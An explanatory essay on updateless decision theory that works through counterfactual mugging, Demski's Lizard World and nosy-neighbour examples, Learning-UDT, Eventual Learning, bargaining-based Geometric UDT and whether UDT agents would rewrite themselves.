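The agent compared the two policies using its original even odds, so it has not updated on anything. But the calculation multiplies each Omega's weight by the probability of the testimony, which gives 0.45 and 0.05, the same nine-to-one ratio that Bayes' rule would give. The agent therefore acts as if it had become 90% confident that Omega is honest, while still treating the coin as fair after seeing it land tails.

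It can do both because Omega's character is the same on heads as on tails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give a more delicate example, in which the evidence concerns the coin. (Their heads and tails are swapped here to match Nesov's.) Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration, then makes the toss that counts. What the agent should do depends on the question Omega asks itself on heads.

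In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. The best policy is then to estimate the chance of tails from the demonstration and refuse to pay if that chance is too high. Demski and colleagues use stakes of $10 and $100, which put the cutoff at 10/11. Nesov's stakes put it at 100/101, so an agent that had seen only tails would need 100 in a row before refusing became the better policy.

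In the other version, Omega averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen, and makes the reward more likely the more often the agent would have paid. Under the best policy, the agent ignores the demonstration. Even after a thousand tails in a row, it pays as if the coin were fair, because the average over all possible biases is one half. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent uses a piece of information exactly when Omega takes that information into account in its prediction.

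They also suggest a general rule. An agent's expected utility is the sum, over its possible observations, of each observation's probability times the expected utility given that observation. If the agent's act after one observation has a negligible effect on these probabilities and on how well it does after the other observations, then the act that is best by the prior is also the act an updateful agent would choose. By this rule, an updateless agent learns by default, and only cross-branch dependence gives it a reason not to. However, a broad prior contains a great deal of cross-branch dependence that has nothing to do with Omega.

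### Lizard World

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of a prior with an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They greatly reward an agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory everywhere except in its response to their offer.

Now put the agent on Earth, facing an Omega that it knows to be honest. Let L be the prior weight of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. Refusing Omega is worth L × R on average, because the lizards reward it, and paying is worth (1 − L) × $4,950. The agent refuses when

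L × R > (1 − L) × 4,950.

At Demski's L of one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough. The reward has to exceed $490,050 at L = 0.01, and about $4.95 billion at L = one in a million. A small prior weight on a hypothesis is therefore no protection by itself, because a large enough reward can offset it.

Demski points out that the lizards' offer is itself a counterfactual mugging. The agent refuses to pay Omega because it has accepted this larger offer, giving up a good policy on Earth for a prize in a world where it doesn't live.

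Evidence of being on Earth doesn't reduce the lizards' influence. In the testimony example, evidence reduced the contrary Omega's influence because the testimony seldom appears when Omega is contrary, so a policy of paying after it seldom loses anything in that case. But the lizards reward the agent for what it *would* do if it found itself on Earth with all the evidence of being there. The term L × R therefore stays the same however strong that evidence is, and an agent that had spent eighty years on Earth and was as sure as anyone of where it was could still refuse to pay.

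A fixed prize stops preventing learning if the agent's life is long enough. In the fresh-coin game, paying for T rounds is worth (1 − L) × $4,950 × T. At L = 0.01, this exceeds the value of a single $1 billion prize for refusing every time once T exceeds 2,040. To prevent learning permanently, the prize has to grow with the length of the agent's life, as the losses to the contrary Omega did in the weekly game. For example, at L = 0.01, a prize of $1 million a week for life is worth $10,000 a week by the prior, while paying is worth $4,900.50, so the agent refuses in every round, however many there are.

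### Nosy neighbours

A reader of Demski's post doubted that an updateless agent has any trouble learning, and offered a problem with two envelopes. One contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. Without updating, an updateless agent will do the computation and open the $100 envelope if it has time, and leave both closed if it doesn't.

Demski agreed that such cases are harmless, and replied with the example of an agent that is unsure what it ought to value. Either puppies or rainbows are valuable, with even odds, and the agent can observe which universe it is in. If rainbows are valuable, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If puppies are valuable, filling the universe with them is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. An updateless agent would average 50 by always making rainbows, but 95 by making whatever is valuable in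 the universe it observes.

That changes if each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the other universe. Demski calls these hypotheses *nosy neighbours*. Under a nosy version of the hypothesis that puppies are the true value, puppies in the rainbow universe also count for the full 90.

| Policy | Average value, ordinary hypotheses | Average value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
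| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what the observed universe values | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the best policy is to make rainbows in both universes, so the agent makes rainbows even when it can see that it is in the puppy universe.

Here the hypotheses have to be very nosy. If each counts the other universe at a fraction k of its own, always making rainbows averages 50 + 50k, which beats 95 only when k is above 0.9. But the threshold is the ratio of the two values. If rainbows were worth ten times as much as puppies, a k just above 0.1 would be enough, so a hypothesis with high stakes can override the others while caring only a little about their worlds. (This threshold is not in Demski's reply, but follows from the same numbers.)

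The reader found it hard to see how a nosy hypothesis could make sense, because it was unclear what it would mean for the left envelope to contain $100 even in the world where the right one does. Demski answered that a world can contain facts that serve as a good model of another world. Facts of arithmetic, for instance, include the results of every computation, and some computations simulate other universes in detail. A hypothesis that assigns value to puppies wherever they occur in such computations is formally only about its own universe, but the value it assigns depends on what the agent would do in other universes. Demski added that the argument holds even if nosy hypotheses are nonsense, since a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to rule out without learning.

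The honest Omega has the same structure, so a prior that excluded every hypothesis of this form would protect the agent from lizards and nosy neighbours but would also exclude the honest Omega, and the agent would never pay. Someone content to be mugged by Omega might also accept the lizards' offer as another worthwhile mugging, and Demski recognises that such a person has no problem to solve.

### Heaven, hell and opposite lizards

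One commenter asked whether any of this is specific to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might believe strongly in a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and might therefore never eat one. A reasonable prior would give such gods very little weight, and the commenter thought it would give the lizards very little weight too.

Demski replied that an updateless agent has this problem as well as the lizard problem. An updateful agent has some remedies for the god problem. Each hypothesis about heaven or hell assigns probabilities to observations, so evidence can count against it. A prior that favours simple hypotheses gives less weight to elaborate ones. Whoever trains the agent can also give it feedback on its value estimates, and so teach it to have sensible expectations. Demski thinks none of these remedies works on Lizard World,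 where only the prior weight matters. Evidence about Earth and feedback on value estimates leave that weight unchanged, and a preference for simplicity doesn't especially count against lizards.

Demski is less sure of the simplicity point. Lizards who care about conduct on Earth need a longer description, because the hypothesis has to pick out Earth. Lizards who reward conduct in many worlds don't need the longer description, but if they can give only so much, less of the reward depends on conduct on Earth. Lizards who reward only agents that refuse in every *other* world avoid both difficulties, because a single payment on Earth would forfeit the whole prize.

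The contrast is weaker than it looks in the commenter's own example. A god who does nothing until the agent dies predicts the same observations as no god at all, so evidence can't count against it, and the agent can rely only on simplicity and feedback to discount it. The cases still differ, because the Bayesian who avoids apples thinks that heaven may yet happen, while the agent that refuses to pay Omega on Earth already knows that no lizard will ever reward it.

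Another commenter objected that for every lizard who rewards refusing, there may be an opposite lizard who rewards paying. The agent's behaviour changes only if one side outweighs the other. Demski conceded that the case was overstated, but didn't expect everything to cancel out. The more modest claim is that in many situations, remote possibilities will probably influence an agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its own branch does, unless someone designed the prior with this danger in mind.

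Some arithmetic supports Demski. If each kind of lizard has a weight of 1% and a prize of $1 billion, each contributes $10 million to the calculation. The remaining 98% of the prior, in which Omega is honest, contributes 0.98 × $4,950 = $4,851 in favour of paying. The agent therefore refuses if the lizards who reward refusing contribute over $4,851 more than those who reward paying, an advantage of only about one part in two thousand. The larger the prizes, the more exactly the two contributions have to cancel. They would cancel under perfect symmetry, but a prior based on program length doesn't guarantee that two opposite hypotheses have exactly the same length.

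A different reply is based on agents' limited computing power. Many worlds are both more likely than Lizard World and take less computation to think about, so an agent with limited computing power will do better to consider those first. Lizards with similar limits would have little reason to model Earth. This may well be why no actual agent worries about lizards. But this protection depends on the agent's limits, so it would weaken as the agent's computing power grew.

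### Learning-UDT

Demski defines the missing property. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be the beliefs it would have if it updated on each observation in turn. The agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions match those of UDT with Pₙ as the prior.

The agreement has to be permanent. A reader asked why the agent couldn't follow P₀ for a while and then move on, and Demski clarified that from tₙ onwards every decision must fit Pₙ. Since this includes P₀, the agent must eventually follow its original prior for good, and must also follow each of its later beliefs for good. That is possible only if they all come to recommend the same thing. Learning-UDT is therefore mostly a condition on the prior, and whether the prior can meet it depends on what the agent faces:

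| Situation | P₀ recommends | Later beliefs recommend | Can the agent satisfy Learning-UDT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Omega, fresh coin every week | Paying | Paying on every future toss | Yes |
| Honest Omega, one coin reused, landed tails | Paying every week | Refusing every week | No |
| Fresh coins on Earth, with lizards who offer $1 million a week for always refusing | Refusing every week | Paying on every future toss | No |

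When each round uses a fresh coin, learning how one toss landed gives the agent no information about the next, so the best policy for future rounds is the same under its updated beliefs as under its prior. If a single toss decides every round, seeing the result permanently changes which policy is best under the agent's beliefs, and that policy no longer matches the one its prior favored.

The definition doesn't specify how fast the agent must learn. Demski remarks in a footnote that a completely updateful agent, which acts on Pₙ at time n, would still qualify. That is true where there is no cross-branch dependence. In the fresh-coin game, however, such an agent refuses to pay every time it sees tails, even though paying remains optimal under P₀, so it doesn't meet the definition on a strict reading. Demski has slower learning in mind anyway.

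Agents could also learn if the decision theory were changed so that they eventually update on every fact, which Demski calls Eventual Learning. Learning-UDT instead keeps the decision theory unchanged and requires a better prior. Demski left open whether a prior can be rich enough for an agent to learn about many kinds of problem, including counterfactual mugging, while avoiding hypotheses like Lizard World.

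### Bounding cross-branch dependence

Such a prior would have to limit how much one branch can depend on what the agent does in another. Demski compares this limit to learning theory's assumption that there are no traps, which is useful even though nobody believes it is true of the real world. An updateless agent can't learn if one branch can depend on another forever, so Demski suggests ruling this out by assumption too.

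A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes a similar comparison. An agent that is careful about traps has to rely on its prior, so it can't learn about every opportunity the world might offer. Likewise, an agent that forever acts for the sake of a counterfactual world can't learn, because learning means eventually acting on something like updated beliefs.

The commenter's point leaves room for dependence that fades. A small change to the lizard example, worked out here for illustration, shows the effect. The weight of 0.01, the prize of $1 million a week for life and the fresh-coin game on Earth stay the same, but the lizards now grant the prize with a probability that depends on the agent's conduct in each week separately. Refusing in week 1 adds 1/2 to the probability, refusing in week 2 adds 1/4, refusing in week 3 adds 1/8, and so on. In a life of T weeks, refusing in week n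 is worth $10,000 × T/2ⁿ under the prior, and paying is worth $4,900.50.

An agent that lives for 1,000 weeks refuses for the first 10 and pays from then on. If it lives for a million weeks, it refuses for the first 20, which costs it about ten cents a week on average. The lizards are as likely as before and offer as much, but average regret now goes to zero as the agent's lifespan grows. Even an agent that gave Lizard World a weight of 99% would refuse for only 24 weeks out of 1,000.

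The additions never total more than 1, and any other fixed way of dividing that total among the weeks has the same result in the long run. The division has to be fixed because lizards who knew the agent's lifespan T could add 1/T for each refusal, and the agent would then refuse for life. The requirement that hypotheses not mention the agent's horizon excludes these lizards, as it did the gold-making stove.

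#### Appel's influence measures

Demski credits Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, with some progress on finding suitable priors. Appel measures the *influence* of one situation on another by how much changing the agent's act in the first changes the probability of its observation in the second. If switching the act changes that probability by three percentage points, the influence is 0.03. In Omega's game, the agent's answer on tails has an influence of 1 on whether it receives the $10,000 on heads.

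Appel concentrates on worlds in which the effect of changing one act doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. In these worlds, the total influence on any one observation can't exceed 1. If three acts could each change a probability by 0.4, changing all three so that their effects add up would move it by 1.2, which is impossible. The lizards who add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 fit this pattern.

The lizards who insist on refusal every time don't fit, because one refusal makes a difference only if all the others are refusals too. Appel discusses a similar world, which rewards one exact policy and harshly punishes any departure. If an agent already follows that policy, each of its acts has a large influence on the result, so the total influence grows without limit as the agent's life gets longer. The agent keeps following the policy however much it learns, because it still believes that a single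 departure would have ruined things at the start. This world violates Appel's principle that a belief no observation can refute should place only bounded demands on an agent.

Appel compares influence with probability to determine when an agent stops acting on its early commitments. Here m_b(h) is the influence of the agent's act after history h on what happens in some earlier or merely possible situation b, and μ(h) is the prior probability of reaching h. Roughly, the agent acts for the sake of b when m_b(h) is larger than μ(h), and for the sake of its actual circumstances when m_b(h) is smaller. Appel would like to prove that along every endless history, and for every b, the average of m_b(h)/μ(h) over time goes to zero. Each early situation would then control a vanishing share of the agent's decisions. The limit on total influence isn't quite enough to prove this, since an agent might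 keep deferring to its past self in histories with very low prior probability.

Even Appel's stronger condition permits Demski's weekly game with one coin. Each week's reward on heads depends on only one payment on tails, so each situation on heads affects a single decision and then drops out of the average. But a new situation of this kind arises every week, so an updateless agent pays forever without violating the condition, even though it would refuse if it acted on its updated beliefs. The condition therefore isn't enough for Learning-UDT. Demski's suggestion is stricter because it limits the dependence between whole branches, and it would exclude the weekly game.

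#### Whose beliefs to use

Appel has also sketched a decision procedure, UDT1.01, that uses these measures. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, one of Appel's posts on it, sorts the reasons for an act into effects on the future, effects on the past and effects on other branches, plus a correction for mistakes that the agent's earlier self would have expected it to make. Everything except the effects on the future counts in proportion to influence. If the agent expects such cases to be rare and sets a limited budget for them, the ordinary consequences of its acts will usually decide what it does.

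For effects on other branches, the procedure uses the last beliefs the agent held before it knew which branch would occur. In the fresh-coin game, these are its beliefs just before the latest toss, when it knows everything earlier rounds have shown about Omega but not how this coin will land. The agent can therefore use its experience and still pay. In the weekly game, they are its beliefs before the only toss, when it has no experience of Omega.

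These earlier beliefs don't always bind the agent. The ordinary consequences can outweigh the earlier plan if they turn out to matter far more than the agent's past self expected. In Appel's example, a promise suited to saving one life need not hold when the whole world is at stake. Appel is still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self. The series offers a way to state what a good prior should do and a candidate procedure, but Demski's question about a rich prior that satisfies Learning-UDT remained open.

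### Whether reality respects the bound

Demski imagines a critic who objects to bounding the prior at all. The critic argues that if reality contains no such bound, telling an agent to believe in one is telling it to be deluded. Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that reality doesn't forbid Lizard World or an Omega who reuses one coin forever.

Suppose Omega will reuse one coin every week, but the agent's prior rules this out. The agent may treat each request as if it came from a new toss and pay for the wrong reason, or it may conclude that its payments affect nothing and refuse. If it refuses, it gives up an average of $4,950 a week, as calculated before the toss. An agent that assumes there are no traps takes a comparable risk.

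Demski suspects that the bound has some justification beyond convenience. Cross-branch dependence exists only from an agent's point of view, as when it believes that Omega's simulation matches what it would really have done. An agent with finite computing power can concretely believe in only finitely many such links at a time, so a realistic version of UDT might satisfy the bound automatically. This argument seems stronger for a long list of separate links than for a rule that generates them. Even a very limited agent can believe a short sentence like "Omega will do this every week, using the same coin", which implies a new link for every week of the agent's life.

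## Agents that update late or bargain between branches

If no reasonable prior rules out an Omega who reuses one coin toss forever, a designer can instead change the decision theory so that the agent pays for a while and then stops. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a family of theories of this kind, in which an agent's probabilities can change somewhat without the agent fully updating on its evidence.

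The name "open-minded" comes from a 2023 post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who signs as SMK. In the comments under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three says that their agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility or reflects on how to set priors. Seeing a coin land tails is neither of these, so their agent would presumably keep paying in the weekly game with a single coin, while an agent following Demski's proposals could stop.

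### Eventual Learning

Demski's first proposal, *Eventual Learning*, lets an agent delay updating on its observations. An agent satisfies it if, at each time t, it follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at time f(t) after updating on everything it had seen by then, where f increases with t without limit. When f(t) is earlier than t, the agent has updated on its observations up to f(t), but it treats later ones as UDT treats all observations, without using them to rule out any branch.

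If f(t) = t/2, rounded down, with time in weeks, then in week 30 the agent chooses a policy using its beliefs from week 15, which I will call its working beliefs. The figures for this agent are not Demski's.

The agent's working beliefs never include the current toss, so in the fresh-coin game an agent that initially mildly favours the honest Omega pays every time Omega asks. The working beliefs still gain evidence about Omega, and by week 40 they include about ten heads, more than enough to identify the honest Omega.

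The agent can still react promptly to new events despite the lag, because a policy chosen using old beliefs can depend on those events. If Omega stopped rewarding payers in week 16, the policy for week 30 could already require the agent to stop paying. The lag only delays when the agent stops giving weight to branches that didn't happen.

Suppose the agent is sure from the start that Omega is honest, and Omega's only coin toss, in week 10, lands tails. In weeks 10 to 19, the agent's working beliefs date from week 9 or earlier, when heads was still possible, so it pays ten times, $1,000 in all. From week 20 on, the agent refuses because its working beliefs include the toss.

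Under the strict definition of regret, this agent does as badly as an updateful agent whose commitment to pay expires after ten weeks. Its average regret approaches $4,950 a week, even though it knew all the rules.

An agent that updates late does much better against Lizard World. Suppose Lizard World has a prior weight of 1%, and the lizards give $1 million for each week's refusal, judged separately. An ordinary updateless agent on Earth still refuses for life, even with a fresh coin each week. If the late-updating agent learns for certain in week 10 that it is on Earth, its working beliefs contain no lizards from week 20, and it starts paying. By then it has lost at most 19 × $4,950 = $94,050, so its average weekly loss approaches zero over a long enough life.

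Eventual Learning lets an agent start with a rich prior and still "face facts" eventually, which is what Demski wanted from it. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn. In the single-coin game, no agent can satisfy both UDT and Eventual Learning, because UDT requires it to pay forever and Eventual Learning requires it to eventually refuse.

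### The price of updating late

Suppose Omega will come every week from week 10 to week 109. In week 10 the agent's working beliefs predate the toss, so each further week of paying looks worth $4,950. The 90 weeks from week 20 onwards look worth $445,500 in total, and the agent would gladly commit to paying in all of them. By week 20 it sees the same 90 payments only as a $9,000 cost, and it would spend up to that much to get out of the commitment.

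An agent that predictably changes its mind in this way is dynamically inconsistent. An updateful agent has the same problem, but it changes its mind as soon as it sees the toss. Demski's imagined critic argues that any agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless, though Demski disputes that this settles the matter.

The inconsistency could also prevent the learning that the lag was supposed to allow, because the agent might again commit itself before it has learned enough. In week 1 of the lizard example, the agent would bind itself to refuse forever if it could. Late updating therefore helps only an agent that can't make such commitments, or one whose commitments expire, as Kosoy proposed.

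### How far behind to stay

The outcome now depends on f. The table shows what happens under several choices of f when Omega is known to be honest. Eventual Learning rules out the choice in the last row because f never grows.

| f(t) | Fresh coin every week | One coin, tails in week 10 | When facts from week 10 are settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | Refuses | Never pays | Week 10 |
| t − 1 | Pays | Pays once, $100 | Week 11 |
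| t/2, rounded down | Pays | Weeks 10 to 19, $1,000 | Week 20 |
| log₂ t, rounded down | Pays | Weeks 10 to 1,023, $101,400 | Week 1,024 |
| 0 | Pays | Pays forever | Never |

With f(t) = t, the agent has already updated on tails when Omega asks, so it is an ordinary updateful agent. A one-week lag is enough for the fresh-coin game, but not if Omega shows the agent the coin in week 10 and asks for the money in week 15. With f(t) = t/2, an agent that sees a toss in week s will still pay if asked at any time through week 2s − 1. This period grows with s, so after a toss in week 520 the agent remains willing to pay for ten years.

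With the logarithm, the agent takes nearly 20 years to update on what it learned in week 10, and about 20,000 years to update on what it learned in week 20. This delay makes it reliable at paying Omega, but it also keeps the agent obeying the lizards for 20 years after it has found out that it is on Earth. The last column gives the delay before the agent stops paying for a lost toss, which is also the delay before it stops obeying nonsense, so no choice of f can lengthen one without lengthening the other.

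Demski (2017) had encountered the same difficulty in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, with thinking time instead of weeks. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. For problem number n, the agent first runs the inductor for a short time f(n), such as log n. It uses the resulting crude beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes the better beliefs available at time n and returns an action.

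Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π. If the digit is too hard to compute in time f(n), the agent's crude beliefs leave both outcomes open, and it comes to choose a policy of paying. It then pays even if it knows by time n that the digit went against it. A slower f extends this to easier digits, but as usual the agent also learns more slowly. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it includes no guidance on choosing f. The method also commits the agent to whatever policy its early beliefs select, and Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about its policy and remain consistent.

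Martín Soto describes a similar arrangement with two agents. A small agent with little computing time recommends policies for a big agent to follow far into the future. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly. If the small agent thinks paying Omega is right, the big agent pays for a long time, until the small agent changes its mind. Soto calls this slow-learning policy selection. He thinks it describes real agents better than complete updatelessness does, because it isn't clear how a person's present state of mind could settle what they should do for the whole future.

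Eventual Learning writes the delay in updating into a formula, while in Soto's account the delay comes from the small agent's limits. In both, the agent pays in Omega's single-coin game as long as whatever sets the policy hasn't updated on the toss.

Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, so that even earlier beliefs determine how the agent uses the early ones. With f(t) = t/2 at both levels, the beliefs of week 10 would determine how the agent uses those of week 20 in week 40. In the single-coin game, this only keeps the agent paying until week 39, for $3,000 in all, as a slower f would have done. In the thread under Demski's 2017 post, Soto argued more generally that extra levels give more protection against learning something too soon, but leave more of the choice to beliefs from very early on, when the agent knew very little. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an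 agent can't know which information it should avoid updating on unless it has already thought about that information or was lucky with its prior. This seems right for any rule based only on the age of a fact.

Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which things to be updateless about, but these intuitions vary. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* presents the π version to readers who would happily pay for a lost coin toss every week, in the hope that they will find it harder to keep paying for a digit of π. One commenter did, and leaned towards never paying in the π version, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent with other things we know. Another commenter would be updateless about physical facts and learn about logical ones, and believes that a precise version of this view implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't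 proved it. An agent with this view would apparently pay for the coin indefinitely but stop paying for the digit once it had learned the digit.

### Why stop part of the way?

A commenter on Demski's 2024 post complained that talk of combining the two approaches obscures the choice an agent faces in any one decision, between using what it has learned and gaining from ignoring it. Demski replied that an agent facing many such decisions can accept some offers and refuse others, collecting part of the gain without sacrificing too much in any branch.

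Both are right about the single-coin game. The agent that pays in ten weeks out of 100 gets a tenth of the expected benefit for a tenth of the cost. But if every dollar counts equally, it has no reason to pay only a tenth of the time. Before the toss it should want to pay every time, and after tails it should never want to pay. Demski, following suggestions by Scott Garrabrant and Alexander Appel, looks to bargaining for a reason to pay only some of the time.

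Demski treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties negotiating over the agent's policy, using Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of a deal. A party's fallback is what it gets without a deal, and the rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. The chosen policy also maximises expected utility under some set of weights, but the bargaining determines those weights, so the two outcomes of a fair coin need not get equal weight.

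In Demski's example, Omega comes five times and uses the same coin toss each time. The agent starts with $500, and the fallback in each branch is $0, so the rule maximises the product of final wealth on heads and final wealth on tails. The last column, added here for comparison, shows the ordinary average for a fair coin.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product | Average |
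|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The average rises with each payment, so an agent that values every dollar equally pays all five times. The product peaks at two payments, because each further $100 takes a larger share of the money left on tails, while each further $10,000 adds proportionally less to the total on heads.

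A weighted average can justify stopping at two payments only if heads has a weight of 1/101, or about 1%. At that weight, a payment's benefit on heads exactly balances its cost on tails, so all six rows tie and stopping at two is no better than the other five options.

Repetition itself makes no difference here. A single demand for $200 against a prize of $20,000 has the same product as two ordinary payments, and Demski agreed with a commenter that bargaining has nothing to do with iteration. The result depends on the size of the stake relative to the agent's wealth. An agent with $5,000 and 50 offers would pay 25 times.

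Reusing the coin matters, as Demski suspected. If Omega tosses a fresh coin on each of the five visits, applying the same product rule to all 32 sequences of tosses makes the agent refuse only on the last visit after four tails in a row, when it has only $100 left.

A more ordinary explanation of the table could be that money has diminishing value. The product is largest exactly where the average logarithm of final wealth is largest, with heads and tails weighted equally. An updateless agent that never bargains would therefore also pay twice if it gave the coin even odds and cared about the logarithm of its wealth. Economists often assume something like this about people, for whom an extra $100 matters more when they are poor. The example gives a good reason to stop paying, but that reason may not depend on bargaining.

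### What a branch gets without a deal

The $0 fallback is also hard to defend. Without a deal, the agent refuses Omega and keeps its $500 in both branches. Compared with that outcome, k payments mean that the agent in the heads branch gains $10,000 × k and the agent in the tails branch loses $100 × k, so the agent in the tails branch has no reason to agree to even one payment.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* concedes that in the original game, the branch that pays loses and the branch that benefits has nothing to offer in return. Demski asks the reader to vaguely imagine that paying Omega is part of some larger bargain.

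Both branches can gain from a bargain if there is a second Omega, who uses the same toss but asks for $100 on heads and gives $10,000 on tails to agents who would pay. An agent that pays both Omegas ends up $9,900 better off however the coin lands, so both branches accept the bargain. An updateful agent refuses both and gets nothing. But each branch is now paying for something it receives, which Nesov's game was designed to exclude.

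Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) turns the idea into a definite proposal. The fallback is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent looks for the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback across all its hypotheses. As a commenter pointed out, the product of two losses is positive, so the rule has to exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under any hypothesis.

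The bargain works as intended in the nosy neighbours case. The updateful policy gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 200 and the puppy hypothesis 0. The bargain rules that out, so the puppy hypothesis keeps its 90.

A commenter thought that UDT had this right. If neither hypothesis makes value depend on which universe the agent is in, the commenter asked, why not make rainbows, which are easier to make? Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what the agent wants. If they describe its uncertainty about a true set of values, a policy that might ignore those values completely is a bad risk, even if its average result is better. The argument depends on this second reading and is more about values than coins.

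The proposal does less well with Omega, at least by the following calculations, which are not Demski's. If the parties are heads and tails, the fallback is an updateful agent's refusal, and tails vetoes paying, as before. If the only party is the honest-Omega hypothesis, which covers both coin outcomes, paying gains it an expected $4,950, so the agent pays. If the idle Omega is added as a separate party, the agent refuses again, because paying would cost that hypothesis an expected $50. Here a hypothesis with little at stake, and perhaps a low probability, can block a large gain.

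The lizards do even better in *Geometric UDT*, because they reward updateful behaviour and the fallback is to behave updatefully. They get everything they want before the bargaining starts. Paying Omega on Earth would take some of it away, so they can veto that too. Demski had hoped that bargaining would justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, reasoning that a fair prior shouldn't give much to such a greedy hypothesis. Lizards who rewarded some other odd behaviour would have much less influence, because they would start with nothing.

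Demski recognises a related fault, which arises when two hypotheses value policies in exactly opposite ways. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so at least one of them gains nothing from any permitted policy. The product is then always zero, and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and changes that would do better under all the other hypotheses. In a very broad set of hypotheses, each one may have an exact opposite, and then any change that gains under some loses under others. Demski suggests that the agent might bargain only on behalf of a winning coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one, but doesn't say how to choose the coalition.

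## Which of the two requirements should give way

Late updating and bargaining each satisfy both requirements only in part, and neither includes a principled way to decide how much of each to give up. Some people would rather keep one requirement in full, while others would apply each to a different kind of question.

### The incentive to rewrite oneself

Suppose an updateful agent can edit its own program and knows it is about to play against an honest Omega. If it leaves the program alone, it will refuse on tails and earn nothing. If it edits itself to pay, it expects to gain $4,950. The edit is an improvement by the agent's own standards, so the agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 to make it.

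This is the main argument for keeping updatelessness. The imagined critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* generalises it by arguing that any agent that departs from updatelessness has an incentive to rewrite itself to depart less. An updateless agent seems to have no such incentive, because it already follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to.

The argument supports less than full updatelessness, because the edit is worth making only before the toss. Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, when editing itself to pay would cost $100 and bring nothing. An updateful agent that rewrites itself on its twentieth birthday will pay for coins whose results it learns later, but not for one it has already seen land tails. In effect it adopts its beliefs at twenty as its prior, and these would be fairly sensible. But the incentive exists from the agent's first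 day, and an agent able to edit itself would probably do so before its beliefs were that sensible.

### Whether UDT would leave itself alone

The argument favours UDT only if UDT passes the same test. A decision theory *tiles* if an agent following it would not want to switch to another. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, and doubted that it does when the prior is broad. If Demski can see that a UDT agent with a broad prior has trouble learning, a rational agent should be able to see it too, and might replace UDT with something that learns.

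By March 2025, Demski and colleagues had sketched some theorems. In the simplest, the agent compares complete policies, including policies that edit its own program. For every self-editing policy, the agent could instead follow a counterpart that has the same outward behaviour but involves no editing. The theorem assumes *policy fairness*, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A self-editing policy is therefore never better than its counterpart, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself.

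Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with this result, because the agent chooses everything in one calculation and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. They prove a more realistic theorem for Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time, but that version has a known flaw. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would gain by editing itself, so the theorem has to assume that these failures of coordination don't arise.

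The theorem also limits each edit to a single response and requires the agent to estimate the value of its best future act as accurately as if it already knew which act that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

All these theorems calculate expected utility with the agent's own prior, so they would apply just as well to an agent that refuses to pay Omega for life because of imaginary lizards, since that agent would also choose not to change. Tiling shows that an agent is stable, but a stable agent can still be wrong. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

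#### Earlier and later decisions

A commenter on Demski's 2024 post thinks that UDT fails to tile in some cases. The objection concerns a version of UDT that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. Under the agent's prior, a later decision may be correlated with facts that today's decision is not correlated with.

Suppose a machine will decide in the distant future whether to give up 1 unit to help ten similar machines, each of which faces the same choice. It gains 0.3 units from each of the others that helps. If all eleven decisions are perfectly correlated, the later self expects to gain 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 units by helping. But the machine's decision today about whether to edit its program is not correlated with what the other ten do. An edit that forces the later self to refuse would save 1 unit without changing how much help the machine expects from the others.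 So the earlier self wants the edit, even though both selves use the same prior.

Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is when UDT tiles. The assumption needed here is that an edit that forces a later act has the same correlations as the act itself. Demski called this a big assumption but one in the spirit of UDT. On that view, the world should respond to what an agent does and not to the thinking behind it. Whether an act comes from an early edit or a late decision counts as part of that thinking.

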